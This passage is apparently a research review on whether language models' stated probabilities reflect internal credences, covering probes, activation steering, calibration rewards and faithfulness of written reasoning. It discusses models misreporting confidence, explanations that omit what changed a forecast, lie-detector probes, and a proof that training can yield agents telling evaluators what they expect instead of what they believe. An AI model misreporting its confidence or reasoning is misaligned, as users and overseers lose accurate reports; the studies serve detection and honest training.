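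In other cases the probe's advantage is more than a rescaling. The probe had a higher AUROC than GLM-4.5-Air's stated probabilities, and it still led by 0.11 when Sarfati and colleagues removed runs in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the lead shrank to 0.055 after a similar check and could have been due to chance. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC gains of 0.09 to 0.15 over stated confidence on recall and logical reasoning. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) covers only the half of the statements about which each model was most confident. Within that half, on one set of simple factual statements, a probe separated true from false better than the model's own confidence did in all fifteen models.

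So activations often contain information about whether an answer is right that is not reflected in the stated number. But a model can have this information without having a credence that it misreports.

### Information that predicts outcomes

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference with a forecaster who is paid for accurate predictions and relies entirely on stock tips from an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle says a share will rise, the forecaster predicts that it will fall. The predictions are accurate and based only on the uncle's advice, but they are the opposite of what he believes, and he keeps buying the shares he expects to rise. A probe trained on outcomes is like the forecaster, because it is trained to predict what will happen, whether or not the model believes it.

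Such a probe could be well calibrated even if it detected only whether the articles in the prompt seemed to settle the question. Sarfati and colleagues found that the Eternis forecaster was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and only 26 to 33 per cent of the time when they did not. The probe could therefore give about 0.9 when the articles seemed to settle the question and about 0.3 otherwise. The activations very likely carry that information, since the model has processed the articles, but the model need not have used it to judge how likely its answer was to be right.

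A probe applied at the end of the prompt, before the model answered, reached an AUROC of about 0.76. At that point the activations are the same for all ten answers to a question, so the probe can only separate easy questions from hard ones. In *No Answer Needed*, a probe similarly predicted from a factual question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. That probe's output was also related to whether the model said "I don't know", which is some evidence that it reflects a kind of confidence. The probe worked less well for arithmetic.

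Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to training probes on true and false labels because the labels record what people know. People can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but a model may never have encountered Bissau in training. Training on such labels pushes the probe to give an answer even when the model has none. They add that a score of 0.5 may mean either that the model is undecided or that the probe cannot detect what the model believes. If a probe gives 55 per cent for the pension bill, the model could be unsure about the bill, or it could be confident and the probe could have failed to detect that.

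A probe may also respond to something that usually accompanies truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. That would be a serious fault in a forecasting probe, because a surprising outcome can be described in ordinary sentences, and the bill may be unlikely to pass even if a story about it passing sounds very plausible.

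### Does the written reasoning show what drove the forecast?

If activations are hard to interpret, the reasoning a model writes before it answers is another possible source of evidence about what it thinks, but that reasoning does not always change noticeably when the stated probability does. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt one at a time and measured how much the stated probability and the reasoning changed. In 460 of 1,303 removals, the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23 per cent), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt.

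In these cases an article seems to have changed the forecast even though the explanation doesn't mention it. But some of these shifts may be due to chance, because each forecast was the average of only three runs. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of three has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/3), or about 8 points. Shifts of more than 5 points would then be common even if the article had no effect and so didn't belong in the explanation.

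The researchers also inserted a misleading article, written by another model, into the prompts of 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81.2 per cent of cases, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5 per cent. So the effect of a conspicuous new article showed up in the reasoning much more reliably than the effect of losing an old one. This is partly expected, since a model cannot mention an article that is no longer in the prompt.

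Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, a probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84 per cent of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning did not change, the figure was 78.5 per cent. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector for this reason, but the name is misleading if the question is whether the stated probability is honest. That probability moved in all 107 cases, so a user who asked with and without the article could have seen the effect without access to the activations. The model's explanation was what omitted the effect. Showing that a model conceals its credence would require cases in which the probe's reading moves and the stated probability does not, and even then the probe would have to measure a credence.

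The researchers also measured how much of a forecast exists before any reasoning, using a larger forecaster with 32 billion parameters. They made the model answer immediately by inserting an empty block of reasoning, then compared these answers with its usual ones.

- On the main test questions, the immediate answer was the same as the model's most common answer after reasoning 67 per cent of the time. On a set of news questions from early 2026 this fell to 56 per cent.
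- The average confidence for each question was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test and 0.78 on the 2026 questions.
- Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. Where the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 per cent of the time and ended in the same wrong answer 72 per cent of the time.

So for most of these questions the written argument did not produce the forecast, although it reads as if it did. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that about half the variation among a model's answers to one case came from differences between passages of reasoning, because the forecasting experiment compared averages over ten runs. A particular passage can push one answer up or down while the average stays close to the answer the model would have given immediately.

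How much the reasoning matters also depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to follow two large models as they reasoned. On easy recall questions, the final answer could be read from the activations long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions with several steps, the models worked out much more of the answer during the reasoning. When the text showed a change of mind, the probe's reading usually shifted sharply too, so those passages generally reflected a real change inside the model. A forecast that depends on finding the right sentence in a news article is closer to recall, but one that combines a vote count, a timetable and a threatened rebellion may be more like the multi-step questions.

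Researchers have no agreed way to measure how faithful an explanation is. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that they have only proxies because they don't know a model's underlying reasoning. One proxy is the comparison of wording used in the removal tests, which would not detect an increase in the weight given to one argument if the wording stayed the same. The reasons an assistant gives for saying "80 per cent" are therefore weak evidence of what produced the figure, and even weaker evidence of whether the assistant believes it.

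### Labels and interventions closer to a credence

A probe can be trained on labels that come from the model instead of from the world. *Are Language Models Aware of the Road Not Taken* describes a probe that predicts the distribution of final answers a model would give if it continued many times from a given point. This probe can predict the model's answers correctly even when those answers are wrong. But it measures how often the model would give each answer, which is only one candidate for the model's credence. A trained habit of caution would distort that frequency in the same way as it distorts the answer.

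*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the model's "default belief" as the label for each question. This is the answer the model gives consistently in five neutral trials, when it has no reason to lie. The paper then tests whether probes still recover that answer when the model plays a character who denies it. The researchers kept only questions on which the default answer was correct, to be sure that the model knew it. That filter can't be applied to a forecast about a pension bill still before parliament, because the outcome isn't known yet.

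The labels for training a probe could also come from the model's decisions. Smolin and Wilder estimated one hidden number for each case from a model's decisions at different thresholds. A researcher could train a probe to predict that number from the activations, without using the stated probabilities. If the probe then read 0.55 for the pension bill, that would at least mean the model was likely to act as though the chance were 55 per cent.

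In artificial settings, researchers can calculate what an ideal observer would believe and use that as the label. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six downloadable models long strings of letters such as "F Q V F Q". Each string came from an imaginary machine that moved at random between hidden states, and the chance of printing each letter depended on the state. An ideal observer, who knows how the machine works but sees only the letters, can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it is now in each state. Across 40 machines, simple probes of the activations at the best layer explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variation in these probabilities.

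These labels are much more like credences than labels of right and wrong are, because they are the degrees of belief supported by the evidence the model has seen, regardless of what the machine does next. For most of the machines, the hidden states also affect more than the next letter, so the probe was not just reading a token probability. Balcells and colleagues also showed that the models used what the probe had found. The models predicted about as well as before when the researchers replaced that part of the activations with the values for the correct belief, but much worse when they used the values for an unrelated belief.

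Probing alone could not have shown this. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) also describes probes for the probabilities a model should hold before and after seeing evidence, in this case about which flights a user prefers, but notes that the probes cannot show whether the belief plays any causal part in the model's predictions. The experiment with letters cannot be repeated on real forecasts, because nobody can calculate the ideal probability for a pension bill, but its intervention can still be used on them.

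The researcher could push the activations along the direction the probe reads, towards "the bill will not pass", and watch what else changes:

| What changes after the push | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The stated probability, related forecasts and decisions | The model uses this quantity as a credence |
| The stated probability only | The probe found the number the model was about to write |
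| Decisions and related forecasts, but not the stated probability | The model acts on a credence that it does not report |
| Nothing | The information is present, but the model does not use it here |

The third row shows the result we would expect if the model "knows but doesn't say". The researcher should also push activations in random directions as a control, because any large disturbance can change an answer. Cho and colleagues included such controls when they pushed activations along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. Pushing along that direction changed one model's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points, which shows that the direction affects what the model asserts, but not that positions along it correspond to degrees of confidence.

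Interpreting such an experiment also requires some idea of what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, so the same change in belief can have opposite effects on what a model says. Researchers can go further and trace the circuits that produce the stated number. A developer can also train the model to state the probe's figure without resolving this question, as in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), but the stated number is then only as close to a credence as the probe's figure was.

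### From settled questions to the pension bill

A researcher who trains the probe on labels of right and wrong has to use settled questions and hope that the probe also works on open ones, such as the pension bill.

Probes often transfer badly to new sets of questions. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on one set and tested them on another, AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, so some probes did worse than guessing. Training on several sets together raised the range to 0.73 to 0.91 for all but the smallest models. The forecasting probe transferred better, but its calibration error rose from 0.044 on the main test to 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. The stated probabilities had higher calibration errors on both, at 0.089 and 0.178.

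The probe's 55 per cent therefore means roughly that the model's answer was right 55 per cent of the time on settled questions that produced similar activations. This is a frequency in a reference class, and, as with the treaties with a border dispute, there is no guarantee that the class is the right one for this bill. If most of the training questions were about court dates and football fixtures, the probe may have learned how reliable the model is on those. A pension bill that depends on four undecided members of parliament could produce similar activations for different reasons.

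The researcher also has to assume that the link between activations and outcomes will last. Most of the settled questions available for training were open for weeks or months, so the probe hasn't been trained on forecasts as long-range as one about 2040. Even a slight update to the model may change its activations enough that the probe's weights no longer fit, and someone would then have to collect new labels and retrain the probe.

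## Is the stated number produced from the model's own uncertainty?

Suppose a user asks an assistant how likely a space agency is to launch a telescope by 20 October. The assistant has a credence of 0.8 and answers "80 per cent". The answer matches the credence, but this is a coincidence if the assistant wrote 80 only because people who write about launches tend to give figures around 80. In that case, it would have given the same answer with a credence of 0.4.

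A report in the full sense has to be caused by the state it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a model's description of itself faithful if it is accurate, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. It calls a model whose self-description is faithful but not grounded a "correct confabulator".

Changing the evidence doesn't easily show a user whether an assistant is reporting its own credence or imitating commentators. If engineers find a fuel leak, the assistant's credence should fall, and so should any figure based on it. But commentators would also lower their figures, so an assistant that imitates them would do the same.

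There is some evidence of imitation. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for the training documents behind models' stated confidence. For each answer, they retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence rating. They estimated each document's influence by how similarly training on it and training on the model's reply would change the model. In OLMo2-13B, documents related to the question and answer had more influence in 78 comparisons for every 100 in which documents related to the confidence request did. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 142 to 100.

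So the larger model seems to have learned its confidence partly from text that merely talks about confidence. But when Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the calculation, the ratio fell only from 78 to 75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also suggests that the method reveals little about the stated number itself.

### Changing the activations and watching the number

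A more direct test is to change the network's activations while it runs and see whether the stated number changes. In steering, researchers add a fixed list of values to the activations, often the difference between the average activations for confident and unconfident answers. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another. They can also remove information by replacing activations with their average over many questions. Each test needs a control, such as the same change at a neighbouring token.

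These tests are necessary because a model may not use everything a probe can read from its activations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could predict how settled a model's choice of action was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Yet pushing the activations towards a particular action produced that action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. The researchers knew of no direction that worked in this model, so the pushing method may have been at fault.

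*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) warns that ordinary probes tend to favour directions that the model does not use. In one test, the researchers train a probe for people's years of birth, replace one person's value along the probe's direction with another's, and check whether the decade the model predicts moves towards the second person's.

### When the model forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used these methods to find out where a stated confidence comes from. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a downloadable Google model, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer on a scale of confidence classes.

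The model might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, or it might assess the answer while producing it and retrieve the result later. Changing the model's activations at the line break before the request can distinguish these possibilities. A language model processes text from left to right, so those activations cannot depend on the request. If changing them changes the rating, the rating depends on something the model formed before it reached the request.

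| Change at the line break | Effect on the stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Push towards high or low confidence | Rose or fell accordingly, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 |
| Blot out the answer, then restore the line break's original activations | Partly recovered, having dropped to the lowest class |
| Replace the activations with an average | Partly disrupted |
| Transplant activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one | Fell, beyond the disruption caused by a high-confidence transplant |
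| Stop the last token before the rating from drawing on the line break | Changed in about 21 per cent of cases, against 10 per cent for a control |

Steering, restoring or averaging the activations at the next token had almost no effect. Preventing the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer also had little effect. The model had apparently taken the information for its rating from the answer and stored it at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues found similar results for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters.

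The effects are partial. The 21 per cent comes from a shortened prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With the longer prompt, cutting the same link had no effect, perhaps because the information could pass through the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues think this stored assessment is the main source of the rating in the settings they studied, but probably not the only one.

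Six measures based on the token probabilities of the answer together explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the activations at the line break explained 38 per cent. Changing the activations just before the answer, where the model selects its first word, did not affect the stated confidence. So the stated confidence reflects more than how readily the model produced the answer.

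This is good evidence against the idea that models make up a confidence rating from nothing when someone asks. It also means that part of the rating exists before anything in the text indicates that one will be requested, so that part cannot be tailored to the request. But a model could still adjust the stored assessment to please the user before stating it. And if training has made the assessment too cautious or too bold, a rating that reports it accurately will have the same bias.

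### What "internal confidence" means in a comparison of 30 models

These results help interpret a study that seems to point the other way. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and "internal" confidence in 30 downloadable models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Across individual questions, the average correlation between the two was only 0.135.

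For the eight tasks with fixed answer options, Zhang and colleagues' internal measure is the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the options add up to 1. For the two tasks with free answers, they used semantic entropy, which they calculated by sampling five answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the probability was spread over the groups. Both measures come from the model's output probabilities, not from a belief read from its activations. Zhang and colleagues say that they do not treat token probability as the true uncertainty.

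Stated confidence may correlate weakly with token probability because it draws mostly on something else, as it did in Gemma. The correlation can also be weak when both numbers hardly vary, even if one produces the other. Models trained to follow instructions often gave their chosen option a token probability near 1 and rated their confidence near the top of the scale.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question. All three raised the stated confidence and weakened its relation to token probability. None of this text is evidence about the answer, so the number seems to depend on more than the model's uncertainty. Asking models to make their stated confidence reflect their final-layer probabilities did not significantly help.

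### Components that push confidence up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make stated confidence too high. Two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took wrong answers, replaced each with the right one, and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence. They then traced which parts of the network accounted for the drop.

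Removing the 3,000 most important of the more than 500,000 connections in each model eliminated about three quarters of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. Steering ten components on one set of trivia questions reduced the expected calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama.

The steered numbers are not necessarily closer to the models' credences, because rescaling Llama's stated figures with a standard formula also reduced the error. The formula was fitted on half the questions, and the error on the other half fell to 0.008.

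Zhao and colleagues also replaced the wrong answers with other wrong ones. For example, Qwen had said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. On their internal measure, confidence fell by an average of 8.5 when they substituted the correct answer, 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer such as "priest", and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase such as "board game". They conclude that these components respond to what the model has said, largely regardless of whether it is true.

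A sincere speaker would behave the same way. Someone who believes that Feilden was an architect will have little confidence in "politician", "priest" or "board game". Zhao and colleagues also made this result more likely by excluding the questions on which the right answer raised the model's confidence. The leading components for those questions were entirely different.

The case for misreporting rests more on the components' location and generality. In each model, mostly the same components appeared on all three sets of questions, and in Qwen they overlapped little with those that retrieve the answer. This would make sense if the network adds a roughly constant boost after it has assessed the answer. The stated number would then overstate the model's confidence, but the model would be lying only if it represented the lower figure as its real view.

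But the boost could also be part of how the model forms its confidence. Researchers could suppress the components and check whether the model also becomes less likely to act on its answers. If it does, the model was probably overconfident, and the number it gave reflected that confidence.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran's findings raise a similar question. In eight models, including four that reason, reported confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later decide to give an answer than whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probability predicted both about equally well.

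This gap alone does not show that the reports are dishonest. People act on what they believe, so an honest report of a mistaken belief will predict the speaker's actions better than it predicts the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of reported confidence that token probability could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median AUROC 0.49). He concludes that reported confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer.

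Mistaken belief could still explain this. Suppose a model is more confident in answers that contain familiar names, though familiarity has nothing to do with being right. It will give those answers to the user and sincerely report high confidence in them, but the extra confidence will not predict correctness.

Kumaran also found that the decision whether to withhold an answer was largely settled early. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The model also withheld more answers when its activations were pushed in the direction of low reported confidence, after the part of that direction shared with token probability had been removed. The number and the decision therefore seem to depend on a common internal state, which is better evidence of sincerity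 than if the number had no connection to what the model does.

This state may be a credence or just a readiness to commit to an answer. Raising the penalty for wrong answers could help distinguish the two, because it should reduce a model's readiness to commit but not its credence.

### A test for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues directly tested whether a model's description of itself shares a cause with the behaviour it describes. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character had hidden weights for the five attributes, and the training data showed only which choices were right. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

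After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but only at about 0.25 with the weights the model stated. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences accurately, although nobody had trained it to.

The researchers then added a small set of new weights to each of the two versions and trained it on one new character. They repeated this until they had 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, with only one model in each pair describing itself accurately. For every part of the added weights, they estimated how much it contributed to the choices and how much to the self-description. The similarity between these two sets of estimates averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

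To check that this reflected a causal link, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full effect. In those models, the choices and the descriptions evidently relied largely on the same weights.

This method doesn't require checking whether the description is true, which makes it attractive for one-off events, where nobody can check the forecast in time. But it distinguishes groups of models and can't be used to judge a single report. The similarity scores overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues treat a low score as only weak evidence against a model. All the accurate models were also built on the later version of Qwen, so some of the difference may come from other changes during training. Atkinson and colleagues also knew which weights to examine because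 they had added the ones that held each preference, whereas nobody knows which weights produce a forecast about a telescope.

### When the number is itself the answer

Apart from the experiment with fictitious characters, these studies examine a model's confidence in an answer to a question that already has a correct answer. Even the forecasters that Sarfati and colleagues studied first wrote a short answer and then gave the probability that it was right. An assistant asked how likely a launch is may write nothing before the number, in which case it has no finished answer to assess. Any internal state that the number reflects would have to form while the model reads the question and the news, or while it reasons.

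Probability is also a different quantity from confidence. An assistant that says "20 per cent" may be quite sure that the launch won't happen in time. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the activations that raises the stated probability of the telescope launch from 80 to 89 per cent. To find out what the direction represents, the researcher can ask how likely the telescope is not to launch in time, and can ask about a weather satellite launch that the assistant considers unlikely. The table shows what to expect from three kinds of direction.

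| What the push increases | Telescope launches | Telescope does not | Satellite launches | Satellite does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the push) | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Credence that the launch will happen | 89% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| Certainty, whichever way the model leans | 89% | 11% | 11% | 89% |
| Tendency to write high numbers | 89% | 33% | 33% | 89% |

Only the second row of figures matches what a credence in the launch should produce. A researcher who tested only the telescope question could not distinguish that row from the other two.

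The coin experiments by Li and colleagues come closest to this case, because they ask the model for a number directly. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, inserting a belief into the activations changed the probability the model gave to heads as the next outcome. But when the models were asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, pushing the belief towards heads rather than tails changed the answer by at most half a toss in Llama and five tosses in Qwen3-8B. The state that controlled the next-outcome probability therefore barely affected the stated number. This was not only because the belief was inserted artificially, since a real record of 64 tosses hardly moved Llama's stated estimate either. In the larger Qwen3.8-27B, the inserted belief did change the estimate, by about half as much as a change in the real record did.

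Balcells and colleagues used a stricter test in their experiment with strings of letters. They wrote a belief they had chosen into the activations of Qwen3.5-9B, and the model's predictions then typically fitted that belief better than the one the letters supported. Writing in a random belief did not have this effect. The equivalent test for the telescope example would be to set the assistant's credence to 0.4 and check whether it says about 40 per cent.

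The researcher would also have to rule out copying. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models' forecasts stay close to the market's when the prompt includes market data. The price may have changed the model's credence, or the model may have more or less copied it into the answer. To find out which, the researcher could give the assistant two files that quote the same market price but contain different engineering reports, one of which describes the leak. If the stated probability comes from the model's credence, transplanting the activations that follow the report from one run into the other should change it.

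The transplant might still carry an estimate of what commentators would say about the leak, so the researcher should also check whether the transplant changes what the assistant does, for example whether the assistant books a ship to track the launch. Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number can predict both a strong model's probabilities and its decisions. We would expect this if the probabilities and decisions share a cause, but outputs alone cannot establish that they do.

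A negative result would be hard to interpret if the assistant reasons in writing before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that replacing the activations at the line break with an average had little effect in the model Magistral, because it could recover its confidence from many points in the preceding reasoning. If changing the activations at one position leaves "80 per cent" unchanged, the assistant may have copied the number, or its credence may have reached the answer by another path.

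## Can training make the report honest?

Developers can try to prevent misreports, rather than catch them, by training an assistant on questions whose outcomes they know. Suppose a damaged bridge was due to reopen by 1 May. A developer gives the assistant the news from March, withholds the outcome, asks for a forecast and rewards some answers over others.

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded prediction, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems this way. It solved more problems, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and it became more overconfident. They argue that the reward leads a model to put all its probability on one correct solution.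 The reward doesn't require this, because spreading the probability over several correct solutions would earn just as much.

### Adding a penalty for bad numbers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and earns

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

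where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 70 per cent earns 0.91, and a wrong one earns −0.49. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then *p*², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw, even when right answers get a point. At *p* = 0.6, an honest report would score 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score zero. The Brier penalty is enough when the user asks how likely the bridge is to reopen, because the user has already chosen the event.

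Both papers use a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and a program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the above-average answers and less likely to produce the below-average ones.

Suppose the model forecasts the bridge's reopening four times, at 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. If the bridge reopened, the penalties are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.075. The penalty for 90 per cent is 0.065 below the average, so this update reinforces that forecast, however weak the evidence was in March. The updates balance out only over many questions. The table assumes that, among events that look like this one to the model, 70 per cent occur.

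| Forecast | Advantage if it reopened | Advantage if it did not | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

On average, training favours 70 per cent, as it should. But standard GRPO also divides the advantages in each group by their standard deviation. This shrinks the large penalties for a surprising outcome, and in this example it makes training favour 90 per cent instead. Damani and colleagues left out the division because they thought omitting it might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration.

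Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, but for some questions the researchers had removed the relevant ones. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
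| The same, with a second network supplying the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without the analysis, its calibration error was only 0.09. When the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward was asked for such an analysis, its error fell only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Both models were answering settled questions, though, and training may affect forecasts of future events differently.

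Ma and colleagues object that the combined reward can reduce accuracy. A model trained with RLCR solved 32.8 per cent of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 40.0 per cent for a model trained only to answer correctly. They explain that right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so an update that lowers an overconfident model's confidence also tends to make right answers less likely. Their method, DCPO, applies one reward to the reasoning and answer and another to the tokens that state the confidence. Over five sets of problems, DCPO averaged 60.8 per cent accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, while RLCR averaged 56.5 per cent and 0.139.

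However, DCPO's reward for confidence is not proper. It penalises the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the group's eight answers that were right. Suppose six of the eight are right and the model cannot tell which. The target is then 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Stating 0.75 gives an average gap of 0.1875, while stating 0.875 gives 0.125, so the model gets a smaller penalty by exaggerating. Ma and colleagues' proof that their method leads to the right confidence assumes a proper scoring rule.

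The group's share of right answers would also be less useful for forecasts. If a model solves a mathematics problem in six of eight attempts, the developer can see how reliable it is. But eight predictions that the bridge will reopen are either all right or all wrong.

### A report or a habit?

An agent that has a credence and wants the best expected score will state that credence. But training only makes text that scored well more likely, and an assistant in use gets no score. Friedl and colleagues compare this with an auction, which can induce people to bid what an object is worth to them because the winner receives it. Users want an assistant to be honest even when its answer isn't scored, so training would have to give it a lasting disposition to state its credence.

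Training might instead teach the model to give numbers that tend to score well. For example, the model might learn that about 70 per cent of repairs to public structures finish on time, and say "70 per cent" about the bridge while planning a haulage firm's routes as if the chance were 90 per cent. The second network in Damani and colleagues' comparison learned to predict whether the first network's answers were right, and its calibration error was only 0.07, which shows that good numbers can come from a source other than the answering model's credence. A single large network could contain a similar predictor that has little influence on anything else the network does.

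Testing the model on subjects outside its training gives some evidence about which of these it has learned. A habit of writing lower numbers would improve an overconfident model's calibration on new subjects, but it would not help separate right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's AUROC of 0.68 on the other sets shows that the model learned more than this habit, though it may have learned to recognise hard questions without using a credence.

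Decisions are more informative, if the developer has not trained the model on them. Suppose training lowers the model's stated probability for the bridge from 90 to 70 per cent. If the model chose routes as if the probability were 70 per cent both before and after training, then training has made the report honest. If it chose as if the probability were 90 per cent before training and 70 per cent after, its credence changed and it reported honestly both times. If it still chooses as if the probability were 90 per cent, it has learned to say 70 per cent without believing it.

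Researchers can also alter a belief inside the network. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* did this with two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights to a user whose tastes they have to infer. One was trained on the flights the user actually preferred, and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian observer, which are sometimes wrong because the observer has seen only a few of the user's choices. The researchers wrote a new belief about the user's tastes into the activations and checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief required it and stayed the same otherwise. The version trained on the observer's recommendations scored 0.77, and the other scored 0.52, which is close to chance.

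The researchers also used probes to read each version's beliefs and calculated the best recommendation from them. For the version trained on the observer's recommendations, the calculated choice matched the observer's 86 per cent of the time, barely more than the model's own choice (84 per cent). For the version trained on true preferences, the figures were 78 and 69 per cent, so it held information about the user that it did not fully use. The training target can therefore affect how far a model acts on its beliefs. But these models recommended flights and did not state probabilities.

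### What feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee

Friedl and colleagues prove that a developer who rewards only behaviour cannot be certain of getting an honest agent, even if the feedback was right every time. The proof has four steps:

1. An evaluator grades the agent's answers. The agent earns a point if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess about the truth.
2. The evaluator is right in every training situation. A capable agent that says what it believes then earns as much as one that says what the evaluator will judge to be true.
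3. The evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training, and there the two agents give different answers.
4. If the training procedure is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce either one.

One example is a model that learns to check computer code for errors from programs that a human engineer has labelled correctly. When it later checks a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, it may report the flaw or give the label the engineer would have given.

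The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce the dishonest agent. Real training may favour one agent over the other, for instance because it is simpler for the network to learn, and that could be the honest one. But if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is dishonest, because it gets more reward by repeating those mistakes. Human raters make such a mistake if they reliably prefer a cautious "50 per cent".

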